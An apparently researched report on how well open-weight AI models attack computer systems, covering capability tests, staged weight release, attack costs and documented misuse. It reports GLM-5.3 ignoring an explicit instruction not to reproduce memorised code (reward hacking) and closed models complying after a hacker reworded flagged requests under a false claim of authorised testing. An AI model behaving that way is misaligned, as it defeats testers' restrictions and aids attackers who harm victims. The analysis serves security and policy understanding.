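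The hacking version improved very little and stayed below o3. On simulated networks that required a series of steps, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Most of the failures came from general weaknesses, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach too soon. The team estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional-level puzzles. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live network could not. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, and the company released it.

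This test was more demanding than asking the published model harmful questions. OpenAI did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. But the training data was limited, the tools around the model were simple, and the exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. A better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

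In 2025 OpenAI could reassure itself by showing that gpt-oss was weaker than o3. But a similar comparison with the best closed models is less reassuring in late 2026, because their developers now consider some of them dangerous enough to restrict who may use them.

Comparing a new model with other open-weight models has a different problem, which Wallace and colleagues recognised. Suppose every new model scores three points higher than the best one already available. No single release looks like a big step, but after ten releases the best available model scores 30 points higher. They therefore advised developers to consider total risk as well as marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what attackers could already do.

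A single release can be a big step. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3, its main open-weight rival, scored 32.2%. If OpenAI had asked its second question about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, the answer would have been yes.

A test before release is also limited to the tools available at the time. People can now combine gpt-oss with software and training data that did not exist in August 2025, so Wallace and colleagues' measurements are a good estimate only for that summer.

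*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, mainly criticizes OpenAI for comparing its model with a baseline that keeps changing, under its own rules and without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI's caution could therefore do little to limit what attackers could use, even if its own decision was sound.

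### Holding the weights back

A developer can also release a model in stages. A small group uses it first, while the developer watches what happens and fixes what it can before giving up control of the weights. Staging the release also gives defenders a head start.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back its weights for two weeks. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reported that, according to the model card, the model's cyber skills had developed faster than expected, with the largest gains "further up the exploitation chain", meaning in turning a flaw into a working attack. Z.ai gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects whose maintainers asked for help. It published the weights on 28 August.

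The delay applied only to the main model's weights. Customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's coding products and paid service from launch day. The weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, were already public while Z.ai was still preparing to release the main model's weights.

Z.ai told the public little about how it used the time. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell’AI* (2026) reports that, according to the company, there were about two weeks of safety evaluation and "hardening". The search for software flaws is better documented. By the launch, Z.ai and security teams in China had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. Experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. Z.ai rated 1,097 of the flaws medium to high in severity, but Axios describes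 a group of about that size as high or critical.

Only 53 of those flaws were public at the launch. Z.ai was keeping the rest secret while it notified the affected projects, as is normal, but security researchers often give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Two weeks was little time for volunteers who had more than 2,000 reports to handle between them. Once the weights were out, an attacker could use the same model to look for flaws that the maintainers had not yet fixed.

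The hardening doesn't seem to have lasted. Other developers soon published altered versions of the model, and Anthropic could often prompt even the original into helping with simulated attacks. The original still refused most plainly harmful requests. Without a comparable test of the model as it stood on 14 August, there is no way to tell how much the extra two weeks contributed to these refusals.

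Z.ai also tried to keep some influence through its licence. IlSoftware.it reported that companies must let Z.ai review their security if they offer GLM-5.3 as a service and earn more than a set amount. This may improve safeguards at large hosting companies, which have contracts and reputations to protect. But when Z.ai announced the delay, it acknowledged that it would have no control over other uses of the published weights.

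The two weeks helped mainly by giving defenders some time. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models with the strongest hacking abilities, and they can keep that rule indefinitely.

### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues divide the missing research into 16 problems, which they arrange by stage of a model's life.

| Stage | What researchers still need to work out |
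|---|---|
| Training data | Which kinds of harm filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and larger models; how dangerous abilities arise from harmless data |
| Training methods | How to remove knowledge so that fine-tuning doesn't bring it back; how to replace dangerous knowledge with false beliefs without side effects; how to stop a model from using harmful information that someone supplies |
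| Tampering tests | How to build rigorous shared tests; which alterations to include in a worst case; how to find the strongest attacks and defences without trying every combination; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged release | How to stop attackers from reconstructing the private part of a split model; how to make split models cheap and fast enough; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
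| Tracing models | How to make watermarks that survive alteration; how to trace the ancestry of models on a large scale; how to prove cheaply how a developer trained a model |

Split models could offer a middle option between a hosted service and a full release. The user's computer runs most of the model and the developer's server runs the rest, so the developer can still cut off access. But the two computers have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the part on the server. Encryption is further from practical use, because current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, and GLM-5.3 has thousands of times more.

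Tracing comes too late to prevent the first misuse, but it could help a site such as Hugging Face recognise a banned model under a new name. A developer's digital signature can show that a file is unchanged, but it doesn't help identify a deliberately altered copy. Identifying one requires a watermark inside the weights, and common changes such as compression and fine-tuning can make current watermarks undetectable.

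Casper and colleagues also reviewed what developers disclosed about safety for ten heavily downloaded model families from 2025. The developers of six mentioned safety measures in their choice of training data, and only gpt-oss came with tests of hostile fine-tuning. No developer mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracing. Some companies may have done work they didn't describe, but outsiders can't check or copy it. Z.ai's GLM-4.5 was among the models with no reported safety measures at any of the five stages, so the delay a year later was a change in the company's practice.

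Companies have limited commercial reason to solve these problems. A developer pays for the research and risks making its model less useful, while much of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be attacked. Customers and attackers can also switch to a rival's open-weight model without these protections.

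## How good are open-weight models at attacking computer systems?

By September 2026 the strongest open-weight models could turn known browser flaws into working attacks, and one of them had taken over a small simulated company network by itself. They were less reliable at these tasks than the best closed models, and most estimates put them four to seven months behind.

These findings come from tests in isolated environments. The researchers give the model a goal, some ordinary software tools and a limit on how many tokens it may use. The model then runs a command, reads the result and decides what to try next, without human guidance.

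### Narrow tasks, exploits and simulated networks

A narrow task tests one skill, such as breaking a weak cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Researchers can run dozens of these tasks and score them automatically. But they have already picked the target and made sure a solution exists, whereas a real attacker has to find a weak point and work out how to exploit it.

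Tests of exploit development start with a known vulnerability, for which the model has to write an exploit: working code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should prevent. This is difficult, specialised work that few people could do until recently. The tests usually don't measure whether the model can find the flaw, get the exploit to a victim or do anything useful afterwards.

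A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must carry out a whole attack. The model starts with access to one machine, looks for passwords and weaknesses, and moves from computer to computer until it reaches its goal. This is the closest of the three to a real break-in, but the ranges described here have no security staff watching for intruders, and their designers put in a route to the goal.

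### Narrow tasks: level with closed models from a few months earlier

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 narrow tasks, which it sorted by the experience a person would need to complete them. Eighteen suit someone technical who knows little about security, 25 suit someone with one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

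GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed models of four months earlier. The top level had only eight tasks, though, so each one has a large effect on the score there. DeepSeek V4-Pro did as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

A tight token limit could have hidden differences between the models, since some make better use of extra tokens. AISI therefore repeated the comparison with its full set of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task. The two open-weight models still matched the same closed ones.

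### Exploits: from none to fifty in one summer

The main public test of exploit development is ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, which shows where the flaw is, and tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 marks per flaw, for steps that range from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses.

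The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran this test in the summer of 2026, along with a set of 285 difficult hacking puzzles. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | ExploitBench (share of marks) | Hacking puzzles (share solved) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
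| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 came last on both tests. Among the closed models, GPT-5.5 solved more puzzles than Mythos Preview but was far worse at building exploits. Hacking evidently involves more than one skill, so the gap between an open-weight model and the best closed ones depends partly on which skill researchers test.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it did better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but remained well behind the leading American models. Those models averaged 76.2%, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3 and 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models produced complete exploits, which let an attacker run any code, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 produced none.

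In August, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 runs (12%) when Anthropic tested it on the same 41 flaws, Kumari reported. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 runs (14%), but the difference could easily be chance. GLM-5.2, which shares its base model with GLM-5.3, had built no complete exploits in the joint institutes' test.

Anthropic also has its own test, based on open-source projects that Google automatically checks for flaws. To pass a task, the model must take full control of what a program does next. GLM-5.3 passed four of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview passed six. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed every task, as did Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, according to Tom's Hardware. Four successes are too few to rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos Preview, but they fit the ExploitBench result. GLM-5.3 also found new browser flaws and combined them into an attack when people worked alongside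 it.

Z.ai reports an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3, while Anthropic reports 12%, probably because the two figures measure different things. Z.ai gives GLM-5.2 the same 24.4% as the two institutes do, which suggests that it also gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic's figure covers only finished exploits. A model can earn a lot of partial credit for crashing V8 and corrupting its memory without producing a working attack.

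Developers' own scores still need caution, because a company chooses which tests to publish and how to run them. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as a challenger to Anthropic's restricted Mythos models. According to KrASIA, Z.ai also acknowledged that the model is weaker at deeper exploitation and complete operations than at reviewing code and finding and confirming flaws. In this case, outside tests broadly support the company. CAISI concluded on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

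### Simulated networks: good at the start, unreliable over the whole attack

AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11. It stalled there, level with Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models even when it was new. AISI says its range results are weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has far fewer ranges. It also can't tell from these runs whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had lost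 track of a long plan.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. By then, four publicly released closed models had also completed all 32 steps, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten runs.

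A modest difference in skill can produce a large difference in finished attacks, because every step has to work. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting through each of the 32 steps:

chance of finishing = (chance of completing one step)³²

A model that succeeds at each step 93% of the time finishes about one run in ten, like Kimi K3. If it succeeds 99% of the time, it finishes about seven in ten, like the best closed model. These percentages are only an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one. Still, they help explain why GLM-5.2 could match Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks and fall behind it on a long attack. A fairly small improvement in open-weight models could therefore greatly increase the number of attacks they complete.

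The range is easier to attack than a well-run company's network in one important way. A model that tries 50 wrong passwords on the range only wastes tokens. On a real network, those attempts might set off an alert, and someone could disconnect the machine the attacker was using. The results therefore apply best to organisations that don't monitor their networks closely, such as a small firm without security staff.

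### Irregular's 13 scenarios

The security firm Irregular also tests whole attacks, using scenarios based on real incidents. The model has to choose a route, complete steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails.

GLM-5.2 solved none of these long scenarios, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026). It often finished the early reconnaissance or broke into the first system, but then failed to advance the attack. Its technique on shorter tasks led Irregular to rate it roughly level with three closed models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, though less reliable. All three did better on the long scenarios.

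GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. A single success may be luck, so this measure doesn't show how reliably the model can complete a scenario. In those three, it broke into an application, used it to reach internal services, coordinated work on several machines, extracted the target data, and repaired its scripts when they failed. Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

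Irregular then looked at how GLM-5.3 found vulnerabilities that researchers had deliberately added to open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs they examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which makes some of its successes less impressive. Sometimes this memory gave it an early clue, and sometimes it confirmed what the model had already found.

Memorization helps in such a test because the model can find the flaw by comparing the altered code with the version it memorized. It would help much less with an unknown vulnerability in real software, because the memorized version probably contains the same flaw. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, since the code is already in the weights. Irregular has seen closed models use memorized code too, so this may inflate scores for both open and closed models without changing the gap between them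 much.

Using remembered code broke no rules in that test. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output code from memory, but the model repeatedly reproduced it word for word and got the right answers. Irregular treats this as reward hacking, in which a model gets the result its testers reward by ignoring a restriction they care about.

An attacker might not mind if a model ignores restrictions, as long as it breaks in. But this could be a problem for an attacker who needs to stay unnoticed and has told the model to avoid certain machines. If a security team used such a model to test its own network, the model could enter systems the team had placed off limits.

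### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a developer tries to hold the skill down

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, before publishing the weights. It removed cyber-related material from the training documents and practice exercises but kept general programming, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*.

The company compared the restricted model with a similar version trained without these measures. On its internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the restricted model scored 81.0% and the other 90.5%, so the restricted model missed twice as many points. But it did better than its predecessor.

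If these figures are accurate, filtering slowed Moonshot's progress in this field but didn't stop it. That would be expected if much of the skill comes from general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The figures come from Moonshot itself, and The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified them. The 81.0% also isn't comparable with GLM-5.3's 54.4% on ExploitBench, because the tests are different. An attacker could try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning the published weights, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how hard that would be.

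### What it costs to run the attacks

Open-weight models cost much less to run in AISI's tests than the closed models they matched. The table uses the prices that the developers advertise for their own services:

| What AISI compared | Closed model | Open-weight model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 | 1.8 to 1 |
| One range run of 100 million tokens | Claude Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 | 71 to 1 |
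| One narrow task | Claude Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 | 2.5 to 1 |
| One narrow task | Claude Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 | 45 to 1 |

The two kinds of ratio differ because every full range run uses the same number of tokens, while a narrow task ends when the model solves it. GLM-5.2 has a bigger advantage on narrow tasks than on the range, so it probably needed fewer tokens than Opus 4.6 to solve them. DeepSeek V4-Pro has a smaller advantage on narrow tasks, so it probably needed more tokens than Opus 4.5, though its prices are so low that this hardly matters.

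The task costs cover only tasks that both models solved on every attempt, which are likely to be the easier ones. They don't show what a hard task costs or whether the cheaper model can do it. One Opus 4.5 run on the range costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, but the extra runs would help little if the model got stuck at the same step each time.

Low prices matter more when a model succeeds only occasionally, because an attacker can pay for repeated runs. If Kimi K3 has a one-in-ten chance of completing "The Last Ones", ten runs give a 65% chance of at least one success, and 22 runs give 90%. The one-in-ten figure is rough, since it comes from one success in ten runs. On a real network, each failed attempt would give defenders another chance to notice, so repetition suits an attacker with many poorly defended targets better than one who wants to get into a particular bank.

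Anthropic also worked out what it cost to build one exploit. A researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reported that this took 20 minutes of the researcher's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The researcher was a professional, and a beginner might have needed much longer or failed.

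These prices are for hosted services. An attacker who wants to avoid the operator's monitoring has to pay for hardware instead, which costs about $30 an hour for the full GLM-5.3, according to the earlier estimate from Tom's Hardware.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. The several estimates published for 2026 differ mostly because researchers measured different things.

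| Source | Open-weight model | What the researchers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Narrow tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber ranges | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several cyber tests combined | About 4 months |
| CAISI, as reported by Kumari | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Several cyber tests combined | About 4 months |

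AISI's range of four to seven months comes from a single model, GLM-5.2, which lagged by four months on narrow tasks and seven on whole attacks. CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.3 is therefore not clear evidence that the lag has shrunk since AISI's study. CAISI had already found GLM-5.2 about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, so by its measure the lag stayed roughly the same. AISI's earlier estimate of six to ten months, for open-weight models from January to September 2025, is better evidence that the lag has shrunk.

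CAISI combines its tests with a method that psychologists developed for exams. It gives each model a level of ability and each task a level of difficulty, and chooses the levels that best fit all the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI reports ability in points, and 400 more points multiply the odds of success by ten, which would raise that 50% to 91%. The formula lets CAISI compare models that have taken somewhat different tests. But it assumes that one number can describe a model's hacking ability, even though GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on one of the tests that go into that number and lower on another. The number is also less certain when a model has taken few tests, and Kimi K3's is based on ExploitBench alone.

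The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched date from February 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made what AISI describes as some of the largest jumps it has seen. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen cyber tests, mostly of exploit building, and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the previous trend. AISI warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. In August, about four months after Mythos Preview appeared, GLM-5.3 came close to its exploit results. But the best closed models had improved further by then, and the exploit results don't show that GLM-5.3 also matches Mythos Preview at attacking whole networks.

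Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones when a new open-weight model appears, which is when the lag is shortest. If that model matches a four-month-old closed model and no better open-weight model appears for two months, the lag grows to six months. Averaging the lag over time accounts for this growth. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, but that figure is for general ability, not hacking specifically.

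AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, such as adapting its software to them, so it thinks it slightly underestimated what they could do. A determined group would make that effort. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards on the closed models to measure their full ability, and some of the American models in its GLM-5.3 comparison are available only to approved users. An ordinary criminal can't use these models as CAISI tested them, and might find GLM-5.3 more useful than a stronger closed model that blocks the request.

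### How much preparation time a four-month lag leaves

AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers have an open-weight model of similar ability. But fixing flaws takes time as well, and an organisation has only what is left over:

time left = lag − time to find flaws − time to fix them − time to install the fixes

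A hospital group that writes some of its own software might need 30 days to search its code with a closed model, 30 days to write and test the fixes, and 30 days to install them everywhere. These numbers are assumptions, and real organisations vary widely. If open-weight models lag closed ones by four months, the group would finish about 30 days before a comparable open-weight model appears.

| Situation | Lag of 4 months (120 days) | Lag of 7 months (210 days) |
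|---|---|---|
| The hospital group fixes its own software | 30 days left | 120 days left |
| It gets access to the closed model 60 days late | 30 days too late | 60 days left |
| An outside supplier needs 90 days to write the fix | 30 days too late | 60 days left |

The second row is realistic because developers now restrict access to their strongest hacking models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The third row uses the customary 90-day deadline for maintainers to fix a reported vulnerability. This row will often apply because most organisations depend heavily on software that other people maintain.

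"Too late" here means that an open-weight model of similar ability becomes available before the flaw is fixed. An attack won't necessarily follow the same day, because attackers still have to get the model running, choose a target and find that particular flaw. But some attackers may not need to wait for an open-weight model, because they have found a way around a closed model's safeguards.

The hospital group can't change the lag or hurry its suppliers much, but it can install fixes faster. Cutting installation time from 30 days to 10 would add 20 days of margin in every row, though the group would still be 10 days late in the two worst cases.

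## Have open-weight models led to real attacks?

Attackers have used open-weight models in real operations, but the well-documented cases are few and small. The best-documented attacks in which AI did much of the work involved closed models. The strongest sign that open-weight models could now do more is an experiment in which GLM-5.3 repeatedly built working attacks on the current version of Firefox.

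### How to measure the harm a release adds

Written as a formula, the marginal risk of releasing a model is:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

An open-weight model has led to an attack only if the attack wouldn't have happened without it, so counting the attacks in which criminals used a model doesn't measure its effect. Suppose criminals break into 100 companies a month, then 103 a month after a new open-weight model appears. If nothing else has changed, the release added three break-ins a month, even if the criminals used the model in 40 of the 103, because they would have managed the other 37 some other way.

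To measure marginal risk properly, a researcher would have the same attacker go after the same target three times, with different tools.

| The attacker's tools | Main advantages | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools: published exploits, scanning programs, hired help | Cheap and familiar | Hard tasks need rare skills |
| A closed model | The most capable help | The developer may refuse, keep records or ban the account, and it reserves its strongest models for approved users |
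| A self-hosted open-weight model | No developer can see or stop the work | The model is weaker, and a large one needs expensive hardware |

Releasing an open-weight model adds only the help it gives an attacker beyond what they could get from a closed model or do by hand. A hacker who can talk a closed model into helping may gain almost nothing, but someone who can't get the best closed models and couldn't do the work by hand may be able to carry out an attack only because of the release. Nobody can run this comparison on real crimes, so the evidence consists of laboratory tests of parts of an attack and investigations conducted after attacks.

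### Epoch AI's Firefox experiment

Epoch AI tested whether an attacker with a modest budget could use an open-weight model to create working attacks from security fixes that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had published but not yet delivered to users (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). The setup was meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker. For each version of Firefox, the model, GLM-5.3, worked by itself for up to 48 hours with only the information that was public when that version came out. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

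GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. In one attack, the model found an upcoming fix and used the flaw it addressed to gain partial control of the browser, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model then diagnosed the crashes, dropped failed approaches and added further stages until the page could read the file.

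The six results are less independent than they look, because all the attacks on the most recent versions combined the same unpublished flaw with one revealed by a published fix. GLM-5.3 rediscovered the unpublished flaw each time, according to a Russian news report, *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026). Epoch AI reported this flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The next attack would therefore need a new way past the browser's protections, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make such attacks harder. However, the model also found a flaw that no published fix had pointed to, so it did not rely on published fixes alone.

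The $1,000 figure leaves out the cost of getting the method to work. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic offline environment. Six attacks at $1,000 each account for only $6,000 of that. A criminal could skip some of the preparation, because the real Firefox and the real internet are free, but would still need some trial and error. A group planning many attacks could spread that expense across them.

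Similar attacks on Google's Chrome all failed, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on those too. The team doesn't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because the attacks might succeed with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model. Anthropic had already got GLM-5.3-Flash to build a Chrome exploit with a professional's help.

None of the companies hosting GLM-5.3 for the experiment, including Z.ai, refused a request or intervened, so an attacker would have gained little by self-hosting the model in this case. The researchers had described the work as a security exercise, but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would.

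Epoch AI didn't give the same task to a person with ordinary tools or to a closed model, so the experiment measures what GLM-5.3 can do, not its marginal risk. Ament and colleagues say such attacks used to require a lot of time and expertise, or special access to the best closed models. If so, GLM-5.3 would greatly help an attacker who has neither, but would help an intelligence service with its own browser specialists much less.

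### The patch gap, day by day

Firefox's code is public. When its developers fix a flaw, the change appears in the code for the next version before that version reaches users. Anyone can compare the old code with the new, and the change often shows where the flaw is. The patch gap is the time between the fix becoming visible and its reaching users, who remain vulnerable throughout. An attacker can use only what is left of it after building an exploit:

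time to attack = patch gap − time to build the exploit

Firefox now has a new version every week. Suppose one comes out on a Monday with a flaw that is already fixed in the code for the next version.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday, noon | Users receive the new version, and the fix for its flaw is already public |
| Monday, midnight | An attacker as fast as GLM-5.3's best attempt has a working exploit |
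| Wednesday, noon | An attacker who needs the full 48 hours has one |
| The next Monday, noon | Mozilla releases the version that contains the fix |
| The days after that | Users become safe as they install the update and restart the browser |

The attacker has 5 to 6.5 days, plus however long users take to update. If Mozilla released a version every four weeks, the attacker would have at least 26 days. Weekly releases work well against a human expert who needs two weeks to build an exploit, because the fix is out by then. To beat the fastest GLM-5.3 attempt, Mozilla would have to deliver the fix to users within 12 hours of publishing it.

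Ament and colleagues suggest that developers keep security fixes private until they can ship them, and move fixes from test versions to the main release sooner. They also advise against publishing several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws. Keeping all of a program's code secret offers only partial protection, since Anthropic showed that Claude Mythos could work out what Microsoft had fixed in Windows from the finished programs, without the source code. Epoch AI hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do this.

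### From an exploit to a crime

A Firefox exploit works only if someone opens the attacker's page in a vulnerable version of Firefox. Suppose criminals send a link to 100,000 people and 2% open it. If 3% of those visitors use Firefox and half of them have the vulnerable version, the attack reaches 30 computers. The criminals then have to find something valuable in the stolen files, use any passwords before the owners change them, and move the money without getting caught.

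These percentages are made up, and an attacker who put the page on a hacked popular website could reach far more people. In this example, though, the $1,000 of computing for the exploit costs about $33 per victim. The rest of the operation is likely to take more effort. *php2shell*, by Hacktron, a security firm that tests AI models on real flaws, points out that stolen source code and customer records are hard to turn into money, while cryptocurrency and stolen access to AI services are easy to sell.

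Open-weight models can also help with other parts of a crime, some of which need much less skill than building an exploit. In Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, a threat analyst at the security company Halcyon said criminals could now run GLM-5.2 themselves and use it to write fraudulent emails and scripts. A small model on a laptop can already write a convincing email, so a stronger model may add little to email fraud.

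### What spies and criminals have done with open-weight models

The clearest case of state use dates from July 2025, when CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported that someone had emailed malware called LameHug to Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA linked the emails, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence. LameHug got its commands by sending written instructions to Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whereas most malware contains its commands in fixed form. It then ran the commands the model returned, which collected information about the computer and looked for documents.

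APT28 probably gained little from the model, since any competent programmer could have written the same commands into the file. Generating them afresh may make malware harder for antivirus software to recognise, but LameHug had to contact an outside service to do it. It used a hosted copy of Qwen through Hugging Face, so a company could see the traffic and cut off access. Hosting the open-weight model themselves would have given the attackers more privacy.

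A month later the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. PromptLock used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, running outside OpenAI's control, to write code that searched, copied and encrypted files. ESET had found it on a website where people upload suspicious files for checking, and knew of no victims. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a research prototype. PromptLock was therefore not a real attack, but it showed that an attacker could automate much of an extortion attack without a commercial AI service.

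Criminals have also sold each other AI tools for years. In June 2025 the security firm Cato Networks examined two services sold as WormGPT and found that one passed requests to xAI's closed Grok and the other appeared to run on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions another tool, Xanthorox AI, which its makers advertised on criminal forums as a system that runs on private servers.

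Such tools were not very good at hacking at the time. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMs Fall Short in Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation*, the security firm Forescout tested 50 models on finding and exploiting flaws, and all 16 open-source models did poorly. The criminal tools did somewhat better but were unstable and awkward to use. Experienced criminals on underground forums were mostly sceptical, and the enthusiasts tended to be beginners.

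By June 2026, hackers in Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's refusals, Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios. But Baker also said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware that researchers had seen in real attacks weren't very good, and that most attackers lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale. His evidence shows that criminals wanted to use the model, but it doesn't show that they had broken into anything with it.

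### The better-documented attacks used closed models

In June 2026 the research group OALABS described a hacker who had used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. OALABS had received a copy of his working files from a server he used for the attacks. His CV, which he had edited on the same server, gave his full name and showed that he was a young man living in Addis Ababa. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reports that his instructions were often vague, and that Claude worked out how to find exposed services, write the exploit code and collect the data.

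The closed models did little to stop the hacker, who claimed to be doing authorised security tests. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. When he reworded those requests less aggressively, the models complied.

Uren argues that the same hacker could now do as well with Qwen 3.6 on his own computer. That is plausible, because Hacktron finds that open-weight models can handle common flaws in websites at a fraction of the cost. Nobody has repeated the attacks with Qwen to check. Even if Uren is right, a model like Qwen would have added few break-ins in this case, since the closed models already did nearly everything the hacker wanted. He would have benefited mainly because no company could ban him or keep records of his requests.

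State hackers have used closed models as well. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the operation. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own service, banned the accounts and warned the targets.

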